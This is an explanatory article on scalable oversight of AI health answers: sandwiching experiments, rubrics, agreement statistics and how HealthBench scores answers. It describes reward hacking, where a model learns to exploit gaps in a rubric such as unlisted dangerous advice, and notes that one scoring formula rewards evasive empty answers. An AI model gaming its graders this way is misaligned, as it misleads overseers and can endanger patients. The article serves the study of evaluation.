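# Scalable oversight of model answers in specialist domains using graded feedback and rubrics

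## Supervising answers that non-experts cannot judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI model when competent people cannot check its outputs directly, because the checking is too hard, too slow or too costly. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers rely on human graders. These graders score or compare a model's answers during training, which pushes the model towards answers that graders like, and they also judge the finished model. Both steps assume that graders can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most adults can judge a dinner recipe, but most cannot judge an answer about drug interactions, a land covenant or a company's accounts, and those who can are busy and expensive.

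*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes scalable oversight as the task of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Specialist domains already present a milder version of this problem, since someone can judge the answer but the person reading it rarely can.

### A fluent wrong answer

A visitor to HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public's questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A language model answered that the surgery might improve the condition, "but this is not guaranteed". A physician's answer began with "No". The trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by placing a drainage tube between the ribs. The model's hedge reads like ordinary medical caution, and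 a reader who does not know where the air comes from has no basis for checking it.

The exchange comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They collected 150 HealthTap questions, used a model to answer each one, and asked four physicians to rate the accuracy of the model's answers; 44% were in the low-accuracy group. They then ran three experiments with 300 lay participants in all. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and for inaccurate machine answers, and 53% of the time for accurate machine answers. Their confidence was near 4 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong. Participants also rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

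The model in that study is old, and 44% would be a poor result now, but the readers' part of the failure recurred with later models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to work through with either one of three chatbots from 2024 or other sources of their choice. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than in the group without chatbots.

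Part of that drop came from users who left out symptoms. The rest is more relevant to grading, because users had trouble telling which of the chatbots' suggestions were correct. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally wrote down, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. In the worst pair of conversations, two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, which sounds sensible for someone with a bad headache.

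### Too little knowledge, too few experts

Answers in specialist domains are hard to supervise for two reasons. First, lay graders lack the knowledge to judge them, and hiring more lay graders does not solve this. If the graders share a misconception, averaging their verdicts only produces the same mistake more consistently. Second, experts can judge the answers but cannot read enough of them. A cardiologist, for example, cannot grade a hundred thousand answers about heart failure.

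Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, point out that much research on scalable oversight assumes outputs too difficult for any human to judge. They study scarcity instead. When they trained models directly on an expert's scores, the runs used on the order of 100,000 graded samples. At ten minutes per sample, that would occupy one human expert full-time for about eight years. (A stronger language model stood in for the expert, which is how they could afford it.)

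The best-known measurement of the knowledge gap between experts and non-experts is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions released in November 2023. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", so a web search should not be enough to answer them. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, lists 65% accuracy for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Guessing among the four options yields 25%. The catalogue gives those figures for the 198-question "Diamond" subset, but they probably describe a wider set, because according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, a question entered Diamond only if the expert validators got it right and at most one of three non-experts did.

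Models have since outscored both groups on GPQA. OpenAI, which puts the expert baseline at 70%, reports 39% for GPT-4 in late 2023 and 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. As of September 2026, the top score on its list is 95.45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPQA is no longer a useful test of new models, but it remains good evidence that clever people with a search engine can do little better than chance outside their field. Oversight of answers to patients' questions also has to work without the answer key that GPQA provides.

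### Sandwiching

A method of oversight is hard to test when the overseers cannot tell good answers from bad. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed an experimental design for this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model using the tools the method provides, and the method succeeds to the extent that this group's verdicts match those of the more capable group. Cotra's leading example was health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 model that had learned a lot about medicine but tended to answer like a random internet user.

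Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol and ran a simplified trial. In the full protocol, experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In the trial, published answer keys replaced the experts, and the method was simply to let people chat with the model before answering. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole text.

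| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A natural summary is the share of the gap that the method closes:

share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) ÷ (expert − unassisted)

By this calculation, the chat closed about 55% of the gap with the experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. Ye and Benton apply the same idea to trained models and call it "performance gap recovered".

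Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped the best one from each because that person beat the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers do not. More worryingly, access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, and on the questions where their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

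This happened in one transcript, where the question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. Participants had found it useful to restart the conversation and put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, so that contradictions would show. The participant tested two options this way and got conflicting answers. One ranked democratic leadership first and laissez-faire last, while the other ranked "participative" leadership above democratic and called authoritarian the least effective. Both wrongly denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the answer key listed authoritarian. Cross-examination can reveal a contradiction, but it does not tell a non-expert which claim to doubt, and it can miss an error that the answers share.

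One reader of Cotra's post raised a broader doubt, comparing the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows the goal and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually end up with a much better contract. People have had centuries to solve that problem and have not. Another reader worried that the task would be too easy, since a developer could just train the model on a body of expert advice. Cotra answered the first kind of doubt by saying that attempts at sandwiching could prompt the missing ideas.

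Sandwiching relies on experts who outperform the model, and on GPQA they no longer do. Cotra guessed that techniques that work for several groups of people at different skill levels would probably keep working when a model slightly surpasses the best humans, but sandwiching cannot test that extrapolation.

Practical work in medicine, law and finance usually relaxes sandwiching's rule against expert help during the process. It uses a small amount of expert judgment and tests how much supervision that can support. As in sandwiching, the measure is how far the resulting verdicts are from the expert's.

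### Forms of graded feedback

An expert can give feedback on an answer in several forms. The least informative is a rejection, which rules out one answer without identifying what is wrong with it or what a good answer would contain. A pairwise choice, in which the grader picks the better of two answers, also carries at most one bit of information, and it does not show whether either answer is fit to give to a patient. However, two graders can use pairwise choices without agreeing on what 7 out of 10 means.

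Rating scales record how good an answer is in a few labelled steps, from "very bad" to "very good", but people use the steps differently. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommend six steps with no midpoint, because raters tend to choose the middle when there is one. They also recommend correcting for graders who are habitually harsh or generous. A score out of 100 is less precise than it looks. When Ye and Benton had the model Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same piece of work repeatedly, the scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, so a three-point lead in a single grading is very weak evidence of better work.

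Scores, ratings and pairwise choices are holistic grades when they give one verdict on the whole answer. Irrelevant qualities can affect these grades. Hagendorff and Fabi cite a study of model-written summaries in which length confounded the quality ratings. A supervisor who sees only the ratings cannot tell how much they reflect length rather than substance.

A written comment such as "This operation does not treat trapped air; ask about a collapsed lung" identifies both the error and the remedy, and may apply to many other answers. Writing it takes more of the expert's time, and a person or model has to turn it into a number before it can be used in training. The extra detail seems worthwhile, since Ye and Benton found that automated graders trained on an expert's scores alone were much less robust than graders trained on the full written feedback.

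### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores an answer. The idea comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, names four properties: the criteria are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and checkable by independent graders. It also distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no items. HealthBench, a health benchmark with physician-written criteria, uses atomic rubrics.

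For yes-or-no criteria the general formula is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ W

Here mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and W is the sum of the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1. Negative weights penalise faults.

An invented rubric for the emphysema question gives 5 points for stating that the surgery will not fix the problem, 3 for naming a collapsed lung as the usual cause, 2 for mentioning the drainage tube, and −4 for suggesting that the surgery may help. The physician's answer earns 10 ÷ 10 = 1. The model's answer earns −4 ÷ 10 = −0.4, which a designer might raise to 0. A layperson or a cheap model could apply this rubric without knowing any lung medicine, and the physician who wrote it would need to write it only once.

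The first three items are presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. The fourth could become an absence criterion with a positive weight, "does not suggest surgery as a treatment", but then an answer that said only "I don't know" would earn points.

Suppose another answer meets all three presence criteria and then advises waiting a week before seeing a doctor. It also scores 1, because no criterion mentions waiting. This is a failure of rubric coverage, the share of experts' concerns that the criteria address. Such a gap inflates scores in evaluation, and in training the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

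Using a rubric involves writing the criteria, applying them to answers, and checking that the resulting verdicts match those of experts. Different people or models can do each job. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, separate these jobs in a system for grading how AI models report the news. They draw the standards from interviews with senior experts. A largely different pool of experts applies those standards to a sample of answers, and the team then adjusts an automated grader until it reproduces the experts' labels. The standards stay fixed while the grader is adjusted, so nobody can improve the match by changing what the labels mean.

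Checking a model's grading against outside judgment is the hardest step to replace, although it is also the easiest to skip. If the same model writes the criteria and applies them, a misconception can enter the criteria and go unnoticed during grading. Only a comparison with outside judgment will expose it.

### Measuring agreement

Most comparisons between expert and automated grading rely on a few statistics. Suppose an expert and an automated grader each read 100 answers and flag the unsafe ones. The expert flags 20 and the grader flags 25, including 15 of the expert's 20. They disagree on 15 answers, of which 10 are the grader's false alarms and 5 are its misses.

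*Percent agreement* is the share of answers that get the same verdict, here 85%. It is simple to interpret but easy to inflate, because a grader that never flags anything would still agree with this expert on 80% of answers.

*Chance-corrected agreement* subtracts the matches that two graders would produce by accident, given how often each one flags. The common version for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

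κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the agreement expected by chance is (0.20 × 0.25) + (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.65, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The lazy grader's kappa is exactly 0. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with more than two graders, missing verdicts and graded scales.

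*F1* measures how well a grader finds one kind of item. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are right (15 of 25, or 0.60), and recall is the share of the expert's flags that the grader finds (15 of 20, or 0.75). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67. It treats the expert as the reference, whereas kappa treats grader and expert alike. F1 also changes if the target is "safe" rather than "unsafe". Macro F1 avoids choosing a target by averaging the F1 values for all the verdicts.

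*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models form six pairs, so if the grader's ranking reverses one of them, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. A grader that scores every answer 20 points too high can still reach a tau of 1, so it can be used to choose the best model but not to decide whether that model is safe.

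None of these numbers measures correctness. Two graders can agree because they share a mistake. Goldfarb and colleagues warn that two models used as graders may both rate a text "balanced" when a specialist would not. Agreement among people can also be misleading. Hagendorff and Fabi report that researchers judging model-written summaries agreed in 60% of cases in one study and 73% in another. The second study also reported 95% agreement after discussion, but Hagendorff and Fabi distrust that figure because people in groups tend to conform.

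Experts' judgments are the best reference available in most specialist domains, but experts can be wrong and can disagree with each other. On GPQA, which has an answer key, experts missed roughly a third of the questions. When Goldfarb and colleagues had experts judge the neutrality of news answers, the experts' agreement reached an alpha of 0.72, and the automated grader scored an F1 of 0.86 against their consensus. The team attributes some of the remaining disagreement to "reasonable pluralism", meaning that informed people continue to differ. It sends these cases to a larger panel, which decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. The automated grader then learns to treat the majority's answer as correct.

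## Yes-or-no questions for human graders of health answers

Graders sometimes disagree because the question is vague. Health evaluations commonly use Likert scales, which run from "disagree" to "agree". Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, report that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. Even so, the team, mostly Google staff, suggests in its framework measuring each quality with a single statement on a Likert scale.

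One remedy is to replace the rating with smaller questions that leave less to interpretation. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends this for truthfulness, where graders should extract the facts and verify each one. *LongEval* (2023) had already found some evidence for this approach in model-written summaries. When graders judged a summary's faithfulness to its source in small units, such as clauses, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

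*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study that tried yes-or-no questions for grading answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The answers drew on a person's own health data, including blood tests and readings from wearable devices. Medical experts and non-experts graded the answers.

### Splitting one rating into many questions

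Over several rounds, the team reworked criteria that called for a Likert rating or a written response until each allowed only "yes" or "no". They called the result a Precise Boolean rubric because a Boolean, in programming, is a value that is either true or false.

A typical broad question, from the related Google project *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), is whether an answer is grounded in the user's personal information, such as their age or an existing condition. To see how such a question might be split into narrower ones, suppose a man with diabetes asks how to lower his risk of heart disease. The model advises him to lose weight, citing his body mass index, and to ask his doctor about his high LDL cholesterol.

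| Question | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| *Rating scale:* How well does the answer use his health data (1–5)? | 4 | 2 |
| *Yes or no:* Does it refer to his weight or body mass index? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it refer to his LDL cholesterol? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it refer to his HbA1c (average blood sugar)? | No | No |
| Does it refer to his blood pressure? | No | No |
| Does it refer to his sleep? | No | No |

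Grader A liked the two readings the answer used, and grader B objected to the ones it ignored. With the yes-or-no questions, both graders score the answer 2 out of 5, and a developer can see which readings are missing.

### Choosing the questions for each answer

Splitting the criteria produced far more questions than people could reasonably work through, and many were irrelevant to a given answer. The team therefore made the rubric adaptive, to show graders only the relevant questions. Three medical experts labelled questions as relevant or not, and their majority vote became the reference. The team then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro do the same labelling, giving it the person's query, the answer and one criterion at a time. Gemini scored an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.83 against the experts' majority vote.

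That F1 is less impressive than it looks. If both figures describe the same pool of questions, the experts must have judged 56% to 79% of them relevant, so a filter that kept every question would have scored an F1 between 0.72 and 0.88.

Graders agreed with each other about as well when Gemini selected the questions as when experts did, and average scores followed a similar trend. Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough. But agreement between graders can't show whether the filter wrongly dropped a question, because they all work from the same shortened list. If the filter drops the question about blood pressure, every grader overlooks blood pressure, and their agreement stays high even though the rubric covers less.

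*RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later Google project with several of the same researchers, tested a similar selection step in two ways. The model's choices matched the experts' 80.6% of the time when the experts chose criteria from scratch, and 92.7% of the time when they reviewed and corrected the model's list. Zhang and colleagues take the second figure as confirmation that the method keeps its clinical rigour. The match may also have been higher because people tend to leave a plausible list alone, so the first figure is safer to rely on.

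### Agreement, time and worsened answers

The Google team measured inter-rater agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which suits numerical scores. In its simplest form it is:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders of the same answer)

An ICC of 1 means that graders never differ about an answer, and a value near 0 means that the score depends mostly on who gave it. The yes-or-no rubric had a significantly higher ICC than the Likert version. The adaptive rubric kept that gain and took about half as long as the Likert questions, for both experts and non-experts.

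The team also checked whether the scores reflected answer quality. They first added health data to the model's prompt in steps, expecting better answers each time. The average yes-or-no score rose as they added data, while the average Likert rating changed little, particularly when a model did the grading.

In a second test, they deliberately worsened some answers. They took 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or severe obesity from a study of about 1,500 participants and had a model answer health queries for each person twice. One prompt contained the person's full data. The other left out the biomarkers most relevant to the person's condition and told the model not to use personal health data. The yes-or-no scores were consistently much lower for the worsened answers. The Likert scores fell less and inconsistently, so they were not a reliable sign of which answer was worse. However,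 an automated grader produced all the scores in this test.

### Seeing what experts see, or answering alike

Non-experts may agree more for at least two reasons. The questions may direct them to what an expert would notice, or the questions may have become so easy that anybody would answer them alike. For example, checking whether an answer mentions HbA1c takes no medical knowledge. If the model in the invented example had added, "Your HbA1c of 8.1% is excellent," both graders would change a "no" to a "yes" and the score would rise to 3 out of 5, even though the added sentence is wrong because the man's blood sugar is too high.

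Simple arithmetic may explain part of the gain too. When a score adds up many questions, random slips on individual questions partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, from educational testing, predicts the reliability of k equally good questions that each have reliability r:

combined reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten questions with a reliability of only 0.3 each reach 0.81 together, without any grader having learned anything.

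The higher ICC is consistent with all of these explanations. Agreement between experts and non-experts on the same yes-or-no questions would not distinguish between them either, since an easy question is easy for both groups. The test with increasing amounts of data is more informative, because graders who said "yes" out of habit would have produced flat scores. The scores rose, so they do track something in the answers, probably just the use of personal data. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier method as suited only to evaluating how well an answer covers the user's data. More data in the prompt leads to more data in the answer, which raises the score.

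The test with worsened answers provides even less evidence about non-experts, because no people graded those answers. It was also an easy test, since the model had instructions to ignore the data that the questions were about. Together, the results support the claim that non-experts can consistently check whether an answer used someone's data, but they do not show that non-experts can tell whether it used the data correctly.

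To find that out, researchers would need to have lay graders score answers that use all the data but misread some of it, then compare those scores with the verdicts of experts working without the checklist. Zhang and colleagues ran part of this test. They replaced people's readings with plausible but wrong values and scored the results with a broader yes-or-no rubric that also covers medical skills. The score fell in at least 97% of cases in every category of question, compared with 49–58% for an older Google method based on more general judgments. So yes-or-no questions can catch misuse of data if someone writes them for that purpose, though the grader was again a model.

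In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers mark sections of chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They then reduced the marks to a yes-or-no judgment of whether each section contained an error. Pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time, but mostly because both had found nothing wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for that, was 0.15. Medical experts then reviewed the sections where graders disagreed or where a model had flagged an error that the graders had missed. Individual graders had caught only 21% of the errors in the resulting reference.

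Despite their training, the medical professionals caught only 12% of the errors, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. This comparison is rough because the groups graded different sections, but the students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, and the professionals did not. The expert judgments used as the reference are also uncertain. The expert reviewers saw earlier graders' comments, which may have swayed them, and they agreed little where two of them judged the same section (alpha 0.05). Even with a generous allowance for this uncertainty, graders clearly missed many errors despite 85% agreement.

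Medical schools met the same problem when they examined trainees with checklists. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores had poor reliability and no significant correlation with a knowledge test (0.14), while examiners' overall ratings correlated with it at 0.27. Checklists did better in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasounds. Both methods distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. But its items used a five-point scale, so the study is weak support for yes-or-no questions.

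### Physicians grading sentence by sentence

Finer grading can also mean asking the same question about a smaller piece of text. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to real patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written the rest. Three physicians graded each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time, with up to six sentences per answer. In both cases they used a five-point scale, which the researchers later collapsed to three points.

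| Agreement (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The last column has two figures because the researchers counted in two ways. One counts the verdict on each sentence separately, and the other combines them into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer, which is marked incorrect if any sentence is incorrect.

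Finer grading improved agreement on correctness, which a physician can often judge from the sentence alone. It reduced agreement on relevance, which depends on the patient's question and the rest of the answer. One physician called sentence grading "kind of tricky" because the highlighted text still needed its context. Agreement on risk communication stayed low throughout, and the size of its gain depends on the counting method. Graders had to notice when a warning was missing, so they had no sentence to highlight.

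The gain on correctness is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Randolph's kappa bases chance agreement only on the number of possible verdicts (one half for yes or no), not on how often graders use each one. With sentence grading, the average correctness score was about 0.97 out of 1. Two graders who each passed 97% of answers at random would agree 94% of the time, giving a Randolph's kappa of 0.88. By the same measure, Cecil and Freedman's graders would score 0.70 instead of 0.15. Bologna and colleagues also had the physicians regrade six answers. On correctness, the physicians agreed with their own earlier verdicts less often when grading by sentence (86% of the time, against 97%). Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but the result does not suggest that sentence grading made the physicians more careful.

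Sentence grading also changed which answers did well. The physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence, while the models' scores changed much less. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers favoured the models' longer texts, and that grading single sentences removed this bias. That is plausible, but graders of single sentences also cannot mark down a short answer for what it leaves out, so the physicians' answers may have deserved to lose some of the points they lost when graded whole.

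Unlike Google's adaptive rubric, sentence grading was slow, taking 460 seconds per answer compared with 239 for whole answers. Grading only three sentences took about as long as grading a whole answer, and the ratings still correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. This shortcut is reasonable for comparing models but a poor way to approve a single answer for a patient, because the graders may skip a dangerous sentence.

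Bologna and colleagues recommend grading correctness by sentence and relevance by whole answer. For risks, they suggest trying other methods, including checklists. Yes-or-no questions like Google's have an advantage here because a non-expert may not notice that an answer lacks a warning, but can easily check for it once a physician has written the question. For example, one patient in Bologna and colleagues' dataset asked whether the acne drug Accutane would affect a baby if she became pregnant. A physician could write the question "Does the answer say that the drug can cause severe birth defects?"

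## HealthBench: rubrics written by physicians and applied by a model

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses questions of this kind as grading criteria on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message that the tested model has to answer. For these conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria in advance, and a model checks the answers against them.

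### How physicians write the criteria

Each criterion describes one thing an answer might do and assigns it between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", which is dangerous because warfarin is a blood thinner. In the 3,474 conversations they used, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described faults.

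Each criterion also has a label for the quality it assesses. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection, gives the shares as 39% completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness (such as asking for missing details), 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many. These cover behaviour that matters in a class of situations, such as sending someone to emergency care with enough urgency. According to OpenAI, at least two physicians validated them. The 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion form the HealthBench Consensus subset. The HealthBench Hard subset contains 1,000 conversations that models handled badly.

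The specific criteria catch errors that a general criterion misses. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When the criterion was that the summary contained no factually incorrect information, 93.4% passed. But where physicians had named particular false or harmful claims to look for, 22.2% of summaries contained at least one, and so did 28% of those that had passed the general check. A model did all the grading, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is large.

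Physicians also make mistakes when they write criteria, and a grader that applies a flawed criterion perfectly will still produce a wrong score. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had physicians review every criterion. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that an answer should contain. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication, apparently because several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them.

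Other criteria are correct only where the physician who wrote them practises. In a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, an answer could earn 9 points by giving a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues translated the rubric into Japanese and graded 54 answers from 18 models. None earned the points, although most correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. After physicians adapted the criterion, 48 answers earned them.

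*GAPS (2025)*, a rival benchmark that generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, raises the more basic objection that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to graded medical evidence or explain why one item is worth more than another. The objection is fair about the weights, but guidelines contain little about how to talk to a frightened patient, and much of HealthBench tests that kind of judgment.

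### How the model applies them

The grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. It repeats this for each criterion, so one answer may take 10 to 20 gradings. For a negative criterion, "met" means the fault is present.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HealthBench Hard. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a bleeding joint and blood pressure that keeps dropping despite treatment. The AI medical assistant the paper tested recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but did not tell the clinician to call for help.

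| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

HealthBench divides the points earned by the sum of the positive points, so this answer scores −3 ÷ 25 = −0.12. Adding one early sentence about calling for help would raise the score to 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68, because the rubric counts that omission twice. The physicians may well have intended this double counting, since the call for help is the most urgent part of the answer.

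A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, and HealthBench clips only this average to the range 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues describe clipping each answer's score instead, which would turn the −0.12 into 0. That raises the average of any model with negative scores, so the 0.68 they report for their own company's assistant on HealthBench Hard is hard to compare with the 0.46 OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

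### Two denominators

The choice of denominator affects what a score means. Take an invented rubric with weights of +10, +5 and −8, and an answer that meets the first and third criteria. It does one important thing right and commits the fault. On HealthBench it would score:

(10 − 8) ÷ (10 + 5) = 2 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.13

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use another formula to train models on rubric scores. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and also the weight, without its minus sign, of each fault it avoids. The denominator is the sum of all the weights without their signs. The same answer earns 10 for the first criterion, nothing for the second and nothing for the third, because it committed the fault:

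(10 + 0 + 0) ÷ (10 + 5 + 8) = 10 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.43

| What the answer does | HealthBench | Training formula |
|---|---|---|
| Commits the fault and nothing else | −8 ÷ 15 = −0.53 | 0 ÷ 23 = 0 |
| Meets no criterion at all | 0 ÷ 15 = 0 | 8 ÷ 23 = 0.35 |
| Meets the +10 criterion and commits the fault | 2 ÷ 15 = 0.13 | 10 ÷ 23 = 0.43 |
| Meets only the +10 criterion | 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 | 18 ÷ 23 = 0.78 |
| Meets both positive criteria, no fault | 15 ÷ 15 = 1 | 23 ÷ 23 = 1 |

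HealthBench's denominator counts only points for useful content, so an empty answer scores 0 and a harmful one can score below 0. The training formula in effect turns each negative criterion into a positive one that an answer meets by leaving out the unwanted content. This also rewards caution, and an answer that says nothing gets about a third of the marks.

The two formulas still rank answers to the same question identically, because the training formula only adds a constant to the numerator (here 8) and divides by a different constant. The difference matters when someone sets a pass mark or averages over questions. With a pass mark of 0.4, the answer with the fault fails under HealthBench's formula and passes under the training formula. In an average, the training formula helps an evasive model most on questions with many possible faults.

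The difference probably had no effect on training. The method Mahmoud and colleagues used normally compares each answer only with other answers to the same question and rescales the differences, which cancels both constants. Their training data also contained no negative weights, so the formulas were the same.

Both formulas rank the faulty answer above the empty one, because 10 points outweigh 8. Any weighted sum has this weakness, since enough helpful content can offset dangerous advice unless the penalty exceeds all the points the answer can earn.

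### Checking the grader against physicians

To test whether a model could do the grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. Each case paired one answer with one consensus criterion. GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 cases and found a macro F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with each other.

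OpenAI's paper describes agreement between two physicians, and between model and physician, as ranging from about 55% to 75%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. (That range is probably a breakdown by type of conversation, or a form of F1, because over all cases physicians gave matching verdicts about 77% of the time.)

Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of 0.44, and one that guessed "met" at random 77% of the time would score about 0.50. GPT-4.1's 0.71 is clearly better than both, but modest in absolute terms.

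The check supports only the claim that, on these 34 criteria, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. It does not show that either is right. It also leaves out most of the benchmark. In the conversations that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and OpenAI's physician verdicts cover none of those criteria.

Results from other graders suggest that this gap matters. *MeditronFO (2026)*, a project on medical language models, ran the same check on Google's Gemma-4-31B. Gemma scored 0.698 against 0.672 for physicians, so it passed about as well as GPT-4.1 had. *MeditronFO* then used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Compared with the HealthBench results OpenAI had published for that model, the scores Gemma gave were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, but 6.4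 points lower on HealthBench Consensus.

Inspect Evals found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and its error rate on HealthBench Consensus was 22%, compared with 12%. That test used only 250 conversations per set, and in both projects some of the difference may come from how the teams ran the tested models. Still, both substitute graders were stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the other criteria. Agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria is therefore weak evidence of how strict a grader will be on other criteria, and HealthBench scores from different graders are not comparable.

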